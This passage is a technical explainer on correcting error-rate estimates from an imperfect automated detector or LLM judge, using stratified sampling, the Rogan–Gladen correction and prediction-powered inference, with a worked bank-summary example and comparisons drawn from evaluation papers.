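The bank can find errors faster by labelling a larger share of the flagged summaries. This is called stratified sampling. Suppose the detector flags 2,300 of 10,000 summaries. The bank labels one in five of the flagged summaries and one in 20 of the others, 845 in total. With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it would expect these results:

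| Group | Labelled | Errors found | Each label represents | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 460 | 80 | 5 summaries | 400 |
| Not flagged | 385 | 5 | 20 summaries | 100 |

A random sample of 845 summaries would contain only about 42 errors, while this one contains 85. But the bank has to weight each label by the number of summaries it represents. The weighted sensitivity is 400 / (400 + 100), or 80%. Without the weights it would be 80 / 85, or 94%, because the sample contains too few of the summaries that the diagnostic did not flag. The unweighted specificity would be 50% instead of 80%.

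The estimate still depends heavily on the five errors found among the unflagged summaries. If the annotators had happened to find eight, the estimated sensitivity would be 71%. Labelling only flagged summaries would take even less work, but it would not show how many errors the diagnostic misses.

### Correcting the error rate

The share of summaries that the detector flags can differ from the share that contain errors. In the last row of the earlier table, the detector flags 23% of summaries, although only 5% contain errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening, estimates the true error rate from the flagged share.

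Let f be the share flagged, θ the true share of errors, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The detector flags some real errors and some correct outputs:

f = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

f = (1 − Sp) + θ × (Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the accuracy figures from news, the bank would calculate (0.23 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.70, or 18.6%. With figures from its own chats, it would get (0.23 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.60, or 5%, which is the true rate. The specificity from news makes the first estimate almost four times the true rate.

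*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that judge answers and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured accuracy. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected scores almost never did.

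The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. This denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. The correction multiplies random variation in the flagged share by 1/J, which is 1.7 when J is 0.6 and 10 when J is 0.1. Small samples also make the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's specificity on a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

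#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many automatic verdicts with a few human labels, but it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the detector's total is off in a labelled sample, then subtracts that amount from the total for the unlabelled outputs:

estimate = share flagged in the unlabelled outputs − (share flagged in the sample − share wrong in the sample)

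Suppose the bank has people label 400 random summaries. They find errors in 24 (6%), while the detector flags 96 (24%), so the detector's rate is 18 percentage points too high. If it flags 23% of another 10,000 summaries, the estimated error rate for those is 23 − 18 = 5%.

A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the detector only for an adjustment:

estimate = share wrong in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the unlabelled outputs − share flagged in the sample)

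λ sets how much the detector affects the estimate. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 the detector has no effect. The evaluator chooses the value that gives the narrowest interval. For the bank's detector that is about 0.15, so the estimate is 6% + 0.15 × (23% − 24%), or about 5.9%. This is further from the true 5% than the estimate with λ = 1, but over many samples it varies less.

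*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of each method. The table uses them to show the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the bank's detector and for a much better one. The calculations use the bank's 400 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled summaries and assume a true error rate of 5%.

| Method | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% |
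|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.7 | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.1 | ±1.3 |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 | ±1.2 |

With the weaker detector, the bank would do better to ignore the 10,000 automatic verdicts than to use them with either of the simpler methods, and even PPI++ barely improves on using the human labels alone. All three methods are worthwhile with the better detector.

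Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% when half the outputs are wrong. By the same formula, both must be at least about 96% when 5% are wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

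Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27–30 percentage points wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76–96 points wide, so they barely narrow down how often a model wins.

#### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample that resembles the outputs it will correct. Suppose the bank labelled its sample when 20% of its summaries were wrong, then improved its model so that only 5% were wrong. The detector, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, flagged 32% of the old summaries, which is 12 points too many. It flags 23% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the same 12 points and estimates that 11% are wrong, more than twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives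 5%, because it depends only on the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which haven't changed.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a different method, found the same advantage in a simulation. When the base rate shifted, the Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14 points.

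However, sensitivity and specificity often do change. Chen and colleagues found that the same judge's accuracy varied with the pair of models it was comparing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that ignoring such differences can reverse a comparison. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. When the Rogan–Gladen correction used the same judge sensitivity and specificity for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and neither confidence interval included zero.

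The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but exaggerated Gemma's lead to 13–15 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference means that one model's accuracy figures can't be used for the other, but a small difference doesn't prove that they can. On mathematics questions, for example, the difference in J was small, yet the shared correction still found a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

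For a new task, the safest choice is usually to label a random sample of that task's outputs, and to use PPI++ as well if the detector is good enough to help. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the evaluator has reliable figures for the detector's accuracy on that task and expects the base rate to keep changing.

### Analysing misses and false alarms

A corrected error rate can be accurate even if the detector makes many mistakes, because misses and false alarms partly cancel out. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but they changed the measured rate by only four points. A rate that close would be fine for a monthly report but would not help an employee decide which summaries to reread.

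Sorting the mistakes by type shows what needs repair. On the summaries labelled by Ramnath and colleagues, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 83% for missed turns and 78% for viewpoint distortion, but only 55% for "changed meaning", little better than guessing. All four judges did worst on that type. The researchers suggest that models tolerate changes of meaning more than the annotators did. The definition may also contribute to the low scores, since it covers exaggeration, misread idioms, questions reported as statements and "any other" change to what a speaker said.

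Some signs of failed transfer are visible before the full validation is complete:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags nearly everything | The evidence is too narrow, or the threshold or definition comes from the old task | Read a sample of flagged outputs that people consider correct |
| Scores rise with length | The detector partly measures length | Compare long and short outputs that are equally correct |
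| The "other" category keeps growing | The vocabulary lacks types that the new task needs | Label those cases openly and split the category |
| Annotators disagree about one type | The definition is vague, or they lack the evidence to decide | Rewrite the definition or supply more evidence, then label a new batch |
| The corrected error rate is below zero | The specificity figure is too low for the new task, or rests on too few labels | Label more correct outputs from the new task |

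The last sign can appear as soon as someone reuses old figures. If the detector flagged 8% of the bank's summaries, using the 90% specificity from news would give an estimated error rate of (0.08 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70, or about −3%. With that specificity, the detector would flag about 10% of summaries even if none contained an error, so the 90% figure probably doesn't hold for the chats.

After reading the mistakes, the bank may want to change a definition, the threshold or a judge's prompt. If it does, it needs new labelled summaries for the final test, because changes made to fix the mistakes in one sample will nearly always look successful on that sample.
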